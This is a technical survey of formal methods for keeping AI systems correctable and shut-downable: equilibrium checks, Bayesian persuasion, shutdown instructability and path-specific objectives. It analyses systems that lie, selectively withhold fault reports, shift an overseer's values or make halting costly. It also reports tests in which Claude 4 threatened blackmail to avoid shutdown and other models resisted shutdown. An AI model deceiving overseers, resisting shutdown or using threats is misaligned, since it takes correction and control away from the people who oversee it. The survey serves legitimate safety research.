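Letting the system choose its reports makes no difference. Suppose its only goal is to keep running and it can send any report without penalty. If one report led the overseer to continue and another led her to halt, the system would always send the first. So in equilibrium its reports can't influence her, and she always halts. Every equilibrium meets the target, even though a system with this goal has a clear incentive to deceive a trusting human.

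### Overseers who do not know the system's policy

The lie fails in equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be best against the strategies the others actually use, as if the player knew them. Nakanishi and colleagues consider this requirement too strong and instead assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. Their models contain several possible worlds, each with its own strategy profile, and each player can rule out only some of them. A player is rational if she has no alternative strategy that she knows to be better.

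We can model the lying system with four worlds, since the system either reports honestly or always reports "sound", and the overseer either follows its reports or always halts. Each knows its own strategy but not the other's.

| System's policy | Overseer follows the reports | Overseer always halts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | she gets 8; it runs with probability 0.8 | she gets 0; it never runs |
| Always "sound" | she gets −12; it always runs | she gets 0; it never runs |

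An overseer who follows the reports doesn't know that always halting would be better, since it is better only if the system lies. An overseer who always halts doesn't know that following the reports would be better. An honest system doesn't know that lying would help it, because lying makes no difference if the overseer always halts. Everyone is rational in all four worlds, so rationality is common knowledge. In one of these worlds, the system lies and the overseer believes it, so faulty rounds continue. The lying system therefore fails the check, while the honest system passes because the overseer halts its faulty rounds whichever strategy she follows.

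This check is also more realistic about what an overseer knows, but it appears to be harder to compute. For memoryless strategies, Nakanishi and colleagues place the Nash version in a complexity class just above NP and coNP, while their best upper bound for the new version is exponential. Their models represent knowledge but not false belief, so the overseer can be unsure whether the system is honest, but she can't be wrongly certain that it is.

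### Selective silence as Bayesian persuasion

The selectively silent system works even when the overseer makes no such mistake. She knows its policy, her estimates are correct and her choices are rational, yet 40% of faults continue. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver knows the rule, updates her probabilities correctly and does what is best for her. In their leading example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that half of those convicted are innocent.

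The overseer lets the system continue only if she estimates the probability of a fault to be at most 1/11. By hiding 40% of its faults, the system keeps her estimate at exactly 1/11 when it reports no fault, so it continues with probability 0.88.

No reporting rule can do better, however many kinds of message it uses. Her probability of a fault after the system's message must average 0.2 over all messages, because correct updating doesn't change the average. Let w be the probability that she continues. When she continues, her estimate is at most 1/11, and when she halts, it is at most 1. Therefore

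0.2 ≤ w × 1/11 + (1 − w) × 1,

which gives w ≤ 0.88. To reach this limit, the system has to leave her certain of a fault whenever she halts, and at exactly 1/11 whenever she continues.

This is also why the reports don't benefit her. When she continues, she is indifferent between continuing and halting, so she does no better than if she always halted. Her expected value is therefore 0, compared with 8 if the reports were honest.

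If the system hides exactly 40% of its faults, halting after silence is as good as continuing, so the system passes a check that requires only one good response to meet the target. It passes only because of this tie. If it hid 39%, continuing would be better and the system would fail both versions of the check. An honest system whose detector missed 39% of faults would also fail both, because the target concerns only whether faults continue.

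The overseer could do better by binding herself to a rule stricter than her own interest at the moment of decision. Suppose she commits to halt after silence unless the system hides at most 5% of its faults. A system that wants to run then hides 5% and continues with probability 0.81, and she gets 8 − 1 = 7. But if a system hid 20% anyway, the rule would have her give up rounds worth 4 on average, so without a binding commitment she would be tempted to continue. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats like her rule, and here that exclusion deprives her of almost all the value of the system.

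### Which equilibrium, and whose goals

A game can have both good and bad equilibria. Suppose two overseers know that a fault will make each of them lose 50 unless they both press a switch to halt the system. The effort of pressing counts as a loss of 1. If both press, each loses 1, and neither gains by changing their choice, since not pressing would mean losing 50. If neither presses, each loses 50, but this is also a Nash equilibrium because an overseer who pressed alone would lose 51. The design passes E-Nash, which requires at least one good equilibrium, but fails A-Nash, which requires every equilibrium to be good.

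Gutierrez and colleagues offer a third option for people who can make binding agreements. A profile is in the core if no group of players can jointly change strategy in a way that benefits all its members whatever the other players do. The equilibrium in which neither overseer presses is not in the core, because the two can agree to press and each save 49. If the overseers can reliably make and keep agreements, a specifier can therefore check only the profiles in the core. If the system can disrupt their agreements, A-Nash is the safer choice.

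The check also requires someone to supply the overseer's goals. It caught the preference-shifting system only because it used her new valuation of −30. A modeller who had recorded −100 at her appointment and never updated it would predict that she halts. Similarly, the check on the costly-halt system works only if someone has noticed that halting now lowers her payoff by 20. A specifier could test a range of valuations to find how far the overseer's values would have to shift before she let faults continue. In the running example, continuing becomes worthwhile once she values a faulty round above −40.

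Finally, people are not perfectly rational: they tire, follow habits and overlook reports. An overseer who knew that the lying system's reports were worthless might still act on them out of habit in 70% of rounds, and 70% of the system's faults would then continue. An equilibrium check would predict that none continue. A specifier can replace the equilibrium assumption with a model of how people behave, but the quality of the result then depends on that model.

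### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati move towards such models by letting both the AI and the human learn their behaviour. In their Oversight Game, a trained AI agent proposes an action at each step. The AI side chooses to act on its own ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead.

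The main theorem applies to Markov potential games, in which each player's value splits into a shared part and a private part:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H.

A player's own policy affects its value only through Φ, since the private part of that value depends only on what the other player does. Suppose the AI gains by playing in some situation where it used to ask. Its private part has not changed, so Φ must have risen. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus any change in U_H. Overman and Bayati assume that U_H does not fall when the AI stops asking, so the human can't be worse off when the AI gains from more autonomy. The assumption excludes a human who benefits from being asked, for instance by learning from the questions how the system works.

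The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if a completely safe joint policy exists, there is one that needs the least oversight and that neither player can safely improve on alone. They also show that if each correction reduces the agent's performance on its original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards.

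If the players' private rewards can each differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the theorem guarantees only that a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI leaves the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, this bound is 400. The manipulative systems and their overseer disagree about a faulty round by far more than that, so the bound provides almost no information about them.

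In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati put lava on the route an AI agent had learned to take across a small grid. When the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, the human picked a random action that avoided the lava. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. In the end, the AI asked in about 28% of steps, and the human oversaw in about the same share. The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had to follow unclear instructions using tools such as email or a smart lock. Averaged over ten training runs, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model also played the human, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

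The Oversight Game is almost the reverse of the lying system. It fails the control formula because a human cannot stop an AI that always plays, a design Overman and Bayati chose to isolate the AI's incentive to defer. Its safety depends entirely on how the two sides behave, and the shared reward does not guarantee good behaviour. If the AI always plays and the human always trusts, neither can prevent an unsafe action by changing alone, and trying to would only add a penalty. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and it leaves every violation in place. Training reached the good equilibrium in these experiments, but the game would fail an A-Nash check. The model also leaves out lies and changes in what the human wants, since both players see the same state and their rewards are fixed.

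### Measures of human power

Another approach puts a model of human behaviour into the definition of control. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by roughly how many different goals she could achieve, given her information, her habits and her mistakes. Their human acts from habit some of the time. Otherwise she tends to choose actions that serve her goal, but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive revised formulas from a list of axioms. For person h in state s, the power is

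I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h^g(s)^ζ,

where g ranges over her possible goals and C_h^g(s) is the probability that she would achieve g if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more than luck, and they suggest 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she picks the wrong one 10% of the time, she has log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.7. A system that wore its overseer down until she made such mistakes would therefore reduce her measured power.

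Two further formulas combine people and times:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)) and L(s_t) = −log₂ E(Σ_{u≥t} γ^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ.

P gives extra weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1, P is 1 when two people have 2 bits of power each, but 0.68 when one has 3 bits and the other has 1. L does the same over time. The AI system chooses actions that tend to increase L, which doesn't require guessing what anyone wants.

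We can apply the individual measure, without the discount, to one decision in the running example. Suppose the overseer might want the system halted, want it running, or want it running if it is sound and halted if it is not. She believes what the system reports. If she has the third goal and no information, she lets the system run.

| System | Halted | Running | Runs exactly if sound | Power in bits |
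|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Concealing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| Lying | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Selectively silent | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| Preference-shifting | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Costly-halt | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |

The measure ranks all five systems, including the one that lies, below the honest system because the overseer in this model trusts the system's reports. Heitzig and Potham's later paper allows for such an overseer, since it assumes that people adapt to what they have seen the AI system do and need not know its policy.

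But the preference-shifting system scores lower only because it gives no information about faults. If it reported them all honestly, it would score 1.58, however much it changed her values. The score depends on what she could achieve under each possible goal, regardless of which goal she has, so changing her goal doesn't change the score. The costly-halt system would also score 1.58 with honest reports, unless the list of goals included a halt that keeps the services running.

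An AI system that maximised human power would have some reasons to avoid manipulation. It would tend to commit to clear responses to human instructions, because people can use instructions better when they know how the system will respond. It would also ask for confirmation. In an example from the 2025 paper, a human gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the system does best by asking twice before it obeys.

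The same objective can also reward manipulation. According to the 2025 paper, a system with this objective might give people false beliefs about each other if correct beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. With the two overseers and the shared switch, it could tell each that the other was about to press. The system would also generally disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might even disable its pause button if it judged its help valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. They suggest a penalty for any gap between people's expectations of others' behavior and the system's own predictions of it.

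This kind of penalty, like the rest of the calculation, relies on the system's own predictions. The 2025 paper warns that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. If the model overstated how well overseers see through false reports, the system's lies would reduce measured power only slightly. The behaviour model should therefore come from experiments on how people respond to AI persuasion, conducted without the system's involvement.

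## Requiring that overseers ask for shutdown when it is warranted

An equilibrium check uses the overseer's goals and information to predict whether she will halt a faulty system. A specification can also directly require the system to behave so that she asks for a shutdown whenever one is warranted. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes this requirement and combines it with two other conditions to define shutdown instructability.

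### The informal ban on manipulation

The definition builds on an older list. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, such a system

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least notifies the programmers when one breaks
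- preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Soares and colleagues expect that building a penalty for deception into the system's goal, though an obvious way to enforce the second item, will fail. Suppose a system believes that its programmers meant to give it a different goal from the one it has. It can better achieve its own goal if they think they succeeded. The penalty doesn't remove this incentive, so the system has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

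Manipulation is also hard to define by its effects. In Soares and colleagues' model, a manipulative action puts the system at some disadvantage and lowers the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button. They point out that innocent actions can fit this description too. A system that takes extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible may thereby convince its programmers that they don't need to press the button.

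Carey and Everitt's definition requires that the overseer still make the right request after any influence the system has had on them, without mentioning manipulation.

### The shutdown problem

Their model is a chain of five variables, each of which can affect the later ones:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is what the system does before the overseer decides. H is her decision, which is 0 if she requests shutdown and 1 if she lets the system continue. D₂ is the system's response. S is 0 if the system and any others it has created are off, and U is the overseer's utility. D₂ and S are separate because a system may try to shut down and fail, for instance if it has created other systems that don't obey. The model covers a single decision, but we can treat each decision in a series as its own problem, with everything the system did earlier included in D₁.

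Their example is a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking. A user enjoys the conversation (L = 1) or dislikes it (L = 0) with equal probability. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user, they ask for shutdown when they dislike the conversation and let it continue when they enjoy it. If it manipulates them, they give the opposite instruction. The chatbot then either obeys the instruction or inverts it. The user's utility is U = S(2L − 1), which is 1 for a conversation they enjoy, −1 for one they dislike, and 0 if the chatbot is off.

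### Obedience, vigilance and caution

We write i for the information the overseer has when she decides, and U_off for the utility she would get if the system shut down. A system's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- vigilance: with probability 1, if E[U | i] < E[U_off | i], then H = 0
- caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0.

Obedience corresponds to the control formula. The term do(H = 0) means that we set the overseer's decision to a shutdown request, whatever she would have chosen herself. Like the control formula, obedience therefore concerns what would happen if she acted, and it can hold even if she never does. It is narrower because it assumes one particular policy for the system, while the control formula covers everything the system could do. It also fixes the overseer's strategy, which is to request shutdown.

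Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version of obedience, which covers only the shutdown requests that actually occur. A system whose shutdown switch doesn't work would satisfy this version if it talked its overseer out of ever pressing the switch, so a specification should use the stronger version.

Vigilance requires an overseer to ask for shutdown when it is warranted. This is judged by the correct expectations given her information and the system's actual policy, which may differ from her own estimates. An overseer who lets a harmful system continue because she believes a lie is therefore not vigilant. She may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so an overseer who always asks is vigilant whatever she knows. Better information lets her be vigilant with fewer requests.

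Caution covers systems that make themselves indispensable. If shutting a system down would do enough damage, a vigilant overseer need not ask for it.

The chatbot has four possible policies. All four are cautious, because a chatbot that is off is worth 0 to the user.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| respect and obey | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| manipulate and obey | yes | no | −1/2 |
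| respect and invert | no | yes | −1/2 |
| manipulate and invert | no | yes | 1/2 |

The last policy produces the same conversations as the first. The chatbot makes users give the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down when they dislike the conversation. The users still count as vigilant, because someone who wrongly lets this chatbot continue loses nothing when it shuts down anyway, so only obedience rules the policy out.

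Obedience covers the first, third and fourth items of the older list, since a shutdown request has to take effect and has to shut down any systems that the original system created. Vigilance and caution replace the ban on manipulation. They concern behaviour and its consequences, while Soares and colleagues ban the *attempt* to manipulate. This makes the definition easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the system for intentions, but a system that tried and failed to deceive its overseer could pass.

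### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0 and prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Their proof divides the overseer's possible situations into two groups.

1. In some situations, a shutdown is warranted. A vigilant overseer asks for it and an obedient system complies, so her utility is what shutdown gives her.
2. In all others, her expected utility is at least what shutdown would give her, by the definition of "warranted".
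3. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution adds E[U_off] ≥ 0.

For the honest system in the running example, the first group is the rounds in which it reports a fault, and the second is all the other rounds.

### An overseer who changes her mind

A person who controls an AI should still control it after changing her mind. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed this as a test, called non-obstruction, and suggested that it explains why people want corrigible systems. In Carey and Everitt's version, we change the overseer's utility function and, if necessary, her resulting behavior. The AI's policy is non-obstructive if, after every such change, it still gives her at least as much expected utility as shutdown would (E[U] ≥ E[U_off]).

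They restrict the test to changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. They prove that, under this restriction, a policy is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

One direction follows from the previous proof. By assumption, vigilance still holds after the overseer's values change. Obedience also still holds, because it concerns what happens once she has asked for shutdown, whatever her reasons. The first two steps of the proof then give E[U] ≥ E[U_off] under her new values.

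For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the conditions and construct a utility function that assigns a huge loss to the failure. Suppose the overseer of the honest system overlooks 5% of its fault reports, which lets a fault through in 1% of rounds. By her usual valuation, the system is still worth 8 − 1 = 7. If she instead valued a faulty round at −1,000, the system would be worth 8 − 10 = −2, less than the 0 she would get by halting it.

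Vigilance has to hold with probability 1 because, however rare a lapse is, some set of values makes it disastrous. A designer who is confident about the overseer's values could instead require only that the expected loss from lapses stay below some limit, a standard real people could meet. The guarantee would then no longer cover an overseer who comes to care much more about faults.

The theorem does not use caution, because non-obstruction compares the system only with its own shutdown. The costly-halt system passes that comparison, scoring −12 against −20 for shutdown.

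### Why shutting down at the right time isn't enough

Vigilance requires someone to watch the system all the time. An alternative is a system that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if

E[U | i] < E[U_off | i] implies P(S = 0 | i) = 1.

Shutdown alignment does not include the overseer's request H in its definition. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial, by the same proof as before. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but so is the manipulate-and-invert chatbot.

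The difference appears when the user's values change. Suppose the user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to do as they ask. They gain 1 if it continues when they want it to and lose 1 if it continues after a shutdown request. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot now ignores every shutdown request and shuts down whenever the user wants it to continue, so its average utility is −1/2, whereas having it off would be worth 0. The respect-and-obey chatbot is still worth 1/2 under the new values.

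Similarly, a version of the honest system could halt itself at every fault and ignore the overseer. This version would be worth 8 to her. But if she then learned something that made sound rounds worth −5, she would ask for a shutdown, the system would keep running its sound rounds, and she would get −4 on average.

Carey and Everitt prove that an aligned policy relies on the overseer's instructions when the system is cautious, can shut itself down, does not shut down in every case, and is uncertain about what she wants. Specifically, the system must consider it possible that shutdown is warranted whenever she might ask for it or might wrongly fail to ask. It can then be sure of stopping when necessary only if it lets her decide well and obeys her. This gives no protection against a system that is confident it knows her values, even if it is wrong about them.

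### Applying the three conditions to the running example

For the test systems, U is the overseer's payoff in the current round, and a request means pressing a switch.

| System | Probability that a request halts it | Overseer vigilant? | Value of halting | Average value to her | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | yes | 0 | 8 | yes |
| Concealing | 0.5 | yes | 0 | −2 | no |
| Lying | 1 | no | 0 | −12 | no |
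| Selectively silent | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Preference-shifting, fault worth −100 | 1 | no | 0 | −12 | no |
| Preference-shifting, fault worth −30 | 1 | yes | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Costly-halt | 1 | yes | −20 | −12 | no |

The concealing system is not obedient, because its overseer asks for a halt whenever there is a fault but her request works only half the time. If "request" meant pressing whichever switch works, the system would count as obedient, just as it satisfies the control formula.

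The lying system fails the vigilance requirement. It always reports "sound", and continuing after that report is worth −12, so a halt is warranted, but the overseer doesn't ask for one. An overseer who knew the reports were uninformative would be vigilant, because she would always halt the system. The same system would then pass, with a value of 0. Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of a system and a particular human. A specifier therefore can't assume that a result for one team of overseers holds for another.

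The preference-shifting system passes all three conditions if U represents the overseer's new values, because no halt is then warranted. If U represents her original values, a halt is warranted and she fails to ask for it. The formulas contain only one U, so the specifier has to choose which values it represents. Non-obstruction doesn't settle the choice, because it tests how a policy performs after values change, not whether the system may cause the change.

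The selectively silent system fully meets this requirement. After it reports a fault, continuing is worth −100, and the overseer asks for a halt. After silence, continuing and halting are both worth 0, so no request is warranted. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. The selectively silent system is a counterexample, because it raises its probability of continuing from 0.80 to 0.88 by not reporting 40% of its faults. The theorem guarantees only that the overseer does no worse than she would by halting, so an expected value of 0 satisfies it as well as 8 does.

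Raising the required level of utility doesn't help. Carey and Everitt note that zero can represent whatever level one requires, so we could subtract 8 from every payoff to require as much utility as honest reports yield. Halting would then be worth −8, and even the honest system would fail caution.

It helps to let i include what the system knows about its own faults, as in the belief condition on withheld faults. A hidden fault then warrants a shutdown, and a system that stays silent about the fault fails the requirement because the overseer doesn't ask for one.

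### Threats and dependence

The overseer of the costly-halt system is vigilant without asking for a halt, because continuing at −12 is better than halting at −20. The system fails only the caution condition. Carey and Everitt's own prose description of vigilance, and the summary in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024), require a request whenever continuing has *negative* expected utility. By that wording, this overseer should ask for a halt and lose 20 instead of 12. The formula for vigilance avoids this result because it compares continuing with halting.

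A threat can also give an overseer a reason not to shut an AI down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which the AI model Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Real threats and bluffs violate different parts of the definition. Suppose a system threatens to do 20 points of damage to the overseer if she halts it, and gives her no information about faults. If it would carry out the threat, halting is worth −20 and the system fails caution. If it is bluffing, halting is worth 0 and the system is cautious. But then a halt is warranted, and an overseer who believes the threat doesn't ask for one, so the system fails vigilance.

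One weakness of the formula for caution is that it constrains only an average, E[U_off], whereas Carey and Everitt explain caution as the requirement that the system can *always* shut down without harm. Suppose the supplier pays the overseer 7.5 if she halts a sound system, while halting a faulty one costs her 30. The average is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30 = 0, so the system counts as cautious even though halting a faulty system always costs her 30. Requiring E[U_off | i] ≥ 0 in every situation i would be stricter.

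The other weakness is that someone has to choose the baseline that counts as zero. The costly-halt system fails if the baseline is the overseer's position before she had the system. It passes if the baseline is her position after a shutdown today, now that the system runs her organisation's services, because halting is then worth 0 by definition. The specification should therefore fix the baseline before deployment.

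Even a useful system with no manipulative intent may fail caution. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes people becoming extremely dependent on a powerful system simply because it helps them with so many things. If the costly-halt system reported every fault, it would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 to its overseer, which is better than having no system, but it would still fail caution. An organisation that enforced the condition would have to maintain and pay for other means of running its services. Thorstad similarly argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem in general impose a high "safety tax" by reducing performance.

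### Limits that Carey and Everitt acknowledge

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that picks the policy with the best task performance among those that meet all three conditions. The algorithm is sound, but a designer who could calculate the conditions would already know the true utility function and could have the system maximise it directly, which would make instructions largely unnecessary. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people from errors in this kind of function.

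The definition also permits manipulation that comes with a large enough benefit. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. In the running example, suppose the honest system also talks the overseer into handing over customer data, which makes each sound round worth 7 less to her. Continuing in such a round is still worth 3, so no request is warranted and the system satisfies the definition. The definition would even permit a system to manipulate her into being vigilant.

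Both problems come from judging the overseer's decision by its total consequences. To exclude the data request, a specification would have to compare the system with one that did the same work without the manipulation, and such a system may not exist.

### Substitutes and later work

Designers have to approximate the conditions because they don't have the true utility function. To encourage vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan, training the system to explain the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. Indifference methods, which remove the system's stake in the overseer's decision, might also discourage lying. None of these is likely to ensure vigilance with probability 1.

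They suggest encouraging caution by penalising large or irreversible effects. One method, attainable utility preservation, counts an action as safe only if it leaves a broad set of other objectives about as achievable as before. A system that took over an organisation's services would make it harder for people there to achieve many things without it, so the penalty could discourage the takeover without anyone specifying what those people value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the method to settings where the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation. Its formula for a working off-switch requires that the system end up shut down if it waits and the human replies "off". Like obedience, this requirement leaves open whether the human would reply "off" when shutdown is warranted.

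Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it needs a definition of "shut down". Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had passed its work to others. Carey and Everitt propose that shutdown should ideally end the system's influence and responsibly return control to the user.

Obedience is fairly easy to test once a definition is in place. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solving maths problems learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by another team, three leading models stopped resisting once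 they were told how or why to shut down. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about situations in which a system could do serious harm, and his paper does not address the wider ban on deception.

Obedience can also conflict with the overseer's interests when the system knows more than she does. Overman and Bayati cite work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown. In the running example, an overseer with no information halts every system, including sound ones. A sound system that shared her values would know that obeying leaves her 10 worse off. It could avoid that loss without disobeying by sending her a report she has good reason to believe.

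Gunter and colleagues study whether safe shutdown behaviour in testing carries over to a slightly different environment. For systems that pursue a known reward almost optimally, they prove that a small enough change raises the bound on the expected time until shutdown by only one step. The exception is a system that "plays dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but from which it can return. Their condition requires the system to shut down eventually, but they acknowledge that it does not require obedience or vigilance. A system could meet the condition while resisting shutdown for a time and inappropriately influencing the decision to stop it.

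Conitzer points out that methods based on human requests need people who can judge whether to shut a system down and who will act on that judgement. Vigilance combines these two requirements. Conitzer takes neither for granted, since people may find the system hard to assess or be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. He therefore discusses giving the system the primary goal of being shut down. Designers would place a shutdown button behind barriers that only a dangerously capable system could get past, such as puzzles about what other people think. A system able to manipulate its overseers should find the puzzles easier than manipulation, and so switch itself off. However, the barriers would have to be set at the right level, and the lying system's trick of always reporting "sound" takes little understanding of people, so a system might use it without being able to solve the puzzles.

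*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) restates vigilance as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when it is beneficial. Its method modifies a system's goal so that the system accepts shutdown requests and has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent them. This secures obedience, but vigilance and caution have to come from the original goal. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage preventing requests in ways that require no sacrifice. In the running example, the system can falsely report "sound" without sacrificing anything, so the method doesn't strictly discourage that report.

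## Training the system not to value influence over the decision

Vigilance depends on the overseer, and designers have only indirect control over what she knows, wants or does. They have much more control over the objective they use to train the system. A system that benefits from running has an incentive to lie if its reports affect whether the overseer lets it run. Training that gave it no credit for benefits obtained through her decision would remove that incentive.

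### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Some nodes stand for an agent's decisions, some for its utility, and the rest for anything else that matters. Arrows, which never form a loop, show that one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision means the agent can observe the node it comes from before deciding.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. This decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision has no effect on illness. The lecturer therefore has an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

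*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. In Everitt, Fox and colleagues' *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, the explanation is that we imagine the agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy would change its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some situation o and some alternative action a such that

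E[U_{X_a} | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where U_{X_a} is the utility the agent would get if X alone took the value it would have had under a. There is a simple test for this. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

For the lying system, the path is

report → overseer's belief → her decision → system runs → reward.

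Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for each round it runs. In a faulty round it reports "sound" and gets 1. If the copy of the report that affects her belief had been "faulty", she would have halted the system and it would have got 0. It therefore has an incentive to control what she believes.

An assistant rewarded for the overseer's correct decisions has the same kind of incentive, but would act on it by informing her. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also shows only whether an incentive exists, not how strong it is, and it covers a single decision by a single agent. Everitt and colleagues mention training methods in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state of the world, although its own diagram has no path through that state.

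### Scoring actions as if they had no influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment *delicate* if it is both hard to specify a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers may be unable to describe which beliefs are desirable, or there may be no ethical way to rank them. In other cases, such as the price of an asset, the law forbids influencing it, or the system could tamper with whatever enforces the reward.

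The overseer's valuation of a faulty round fits this description well. Her belief about whether there is a fault fits it less well, because the desirable belief is the true one.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to control the delicate state in five steps.

1. Divide the state into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S.
2. In the diagram, delete the arrows into future values of Z from the system's actions and from S.
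3. Choose a default action, ā, and work out the values that Z would take if the system chose it. Call these Z_ā.
4. Score each possible action a by the reward it would bring if Z took the values Z_ā. For later actions, assume the policy that the system currently expects to follow.
5. Train the system to maximise this score.

The altered diagram has no path from the action to Z, so an optimal system has no instrumental control incentive on Z. In reality, the system's actions still affect Z, but those effects don't count toward its score.

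Suppose Z is the overseer's belief about faults and the default action is to say nothing. An uninformed overseer halts the system, so every report, true or false, gets the score for a halt, which is 0.

### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways of filling in the default values.

| Baseline | Values used for Z | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | those that would follow from a trusted policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
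| State | those predicted by a rule for how Z normally changes | knowledge of how Z normally changes |
| Fixed | a recorded value, such as the initial one | a record of Z, and little expected change |

Suppose overseers generally become stricter in their first year, whatever system they supervise, and move from valuing a faulty round at −100 to −120. A fixed baseline would keep −100, while a state baseline would move to −120. A policy baseline would use the value reached in a simulated year with a system that only sends standard reports. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. With any of the three, the default values must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive to influence the overseers returns.

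A poor default can also stop the system from learning its job. If silence is the default and silence leads to a halt, the system's work scores 0 however good it is. If honest reports are the default, the simulated overseer lets the system continue in 80% of rounds, so the system can learn to do useful work while gaining nothing from its own reports. But this default requires the designers to know which training rounds were faulty.

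### Two experiments

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the way.

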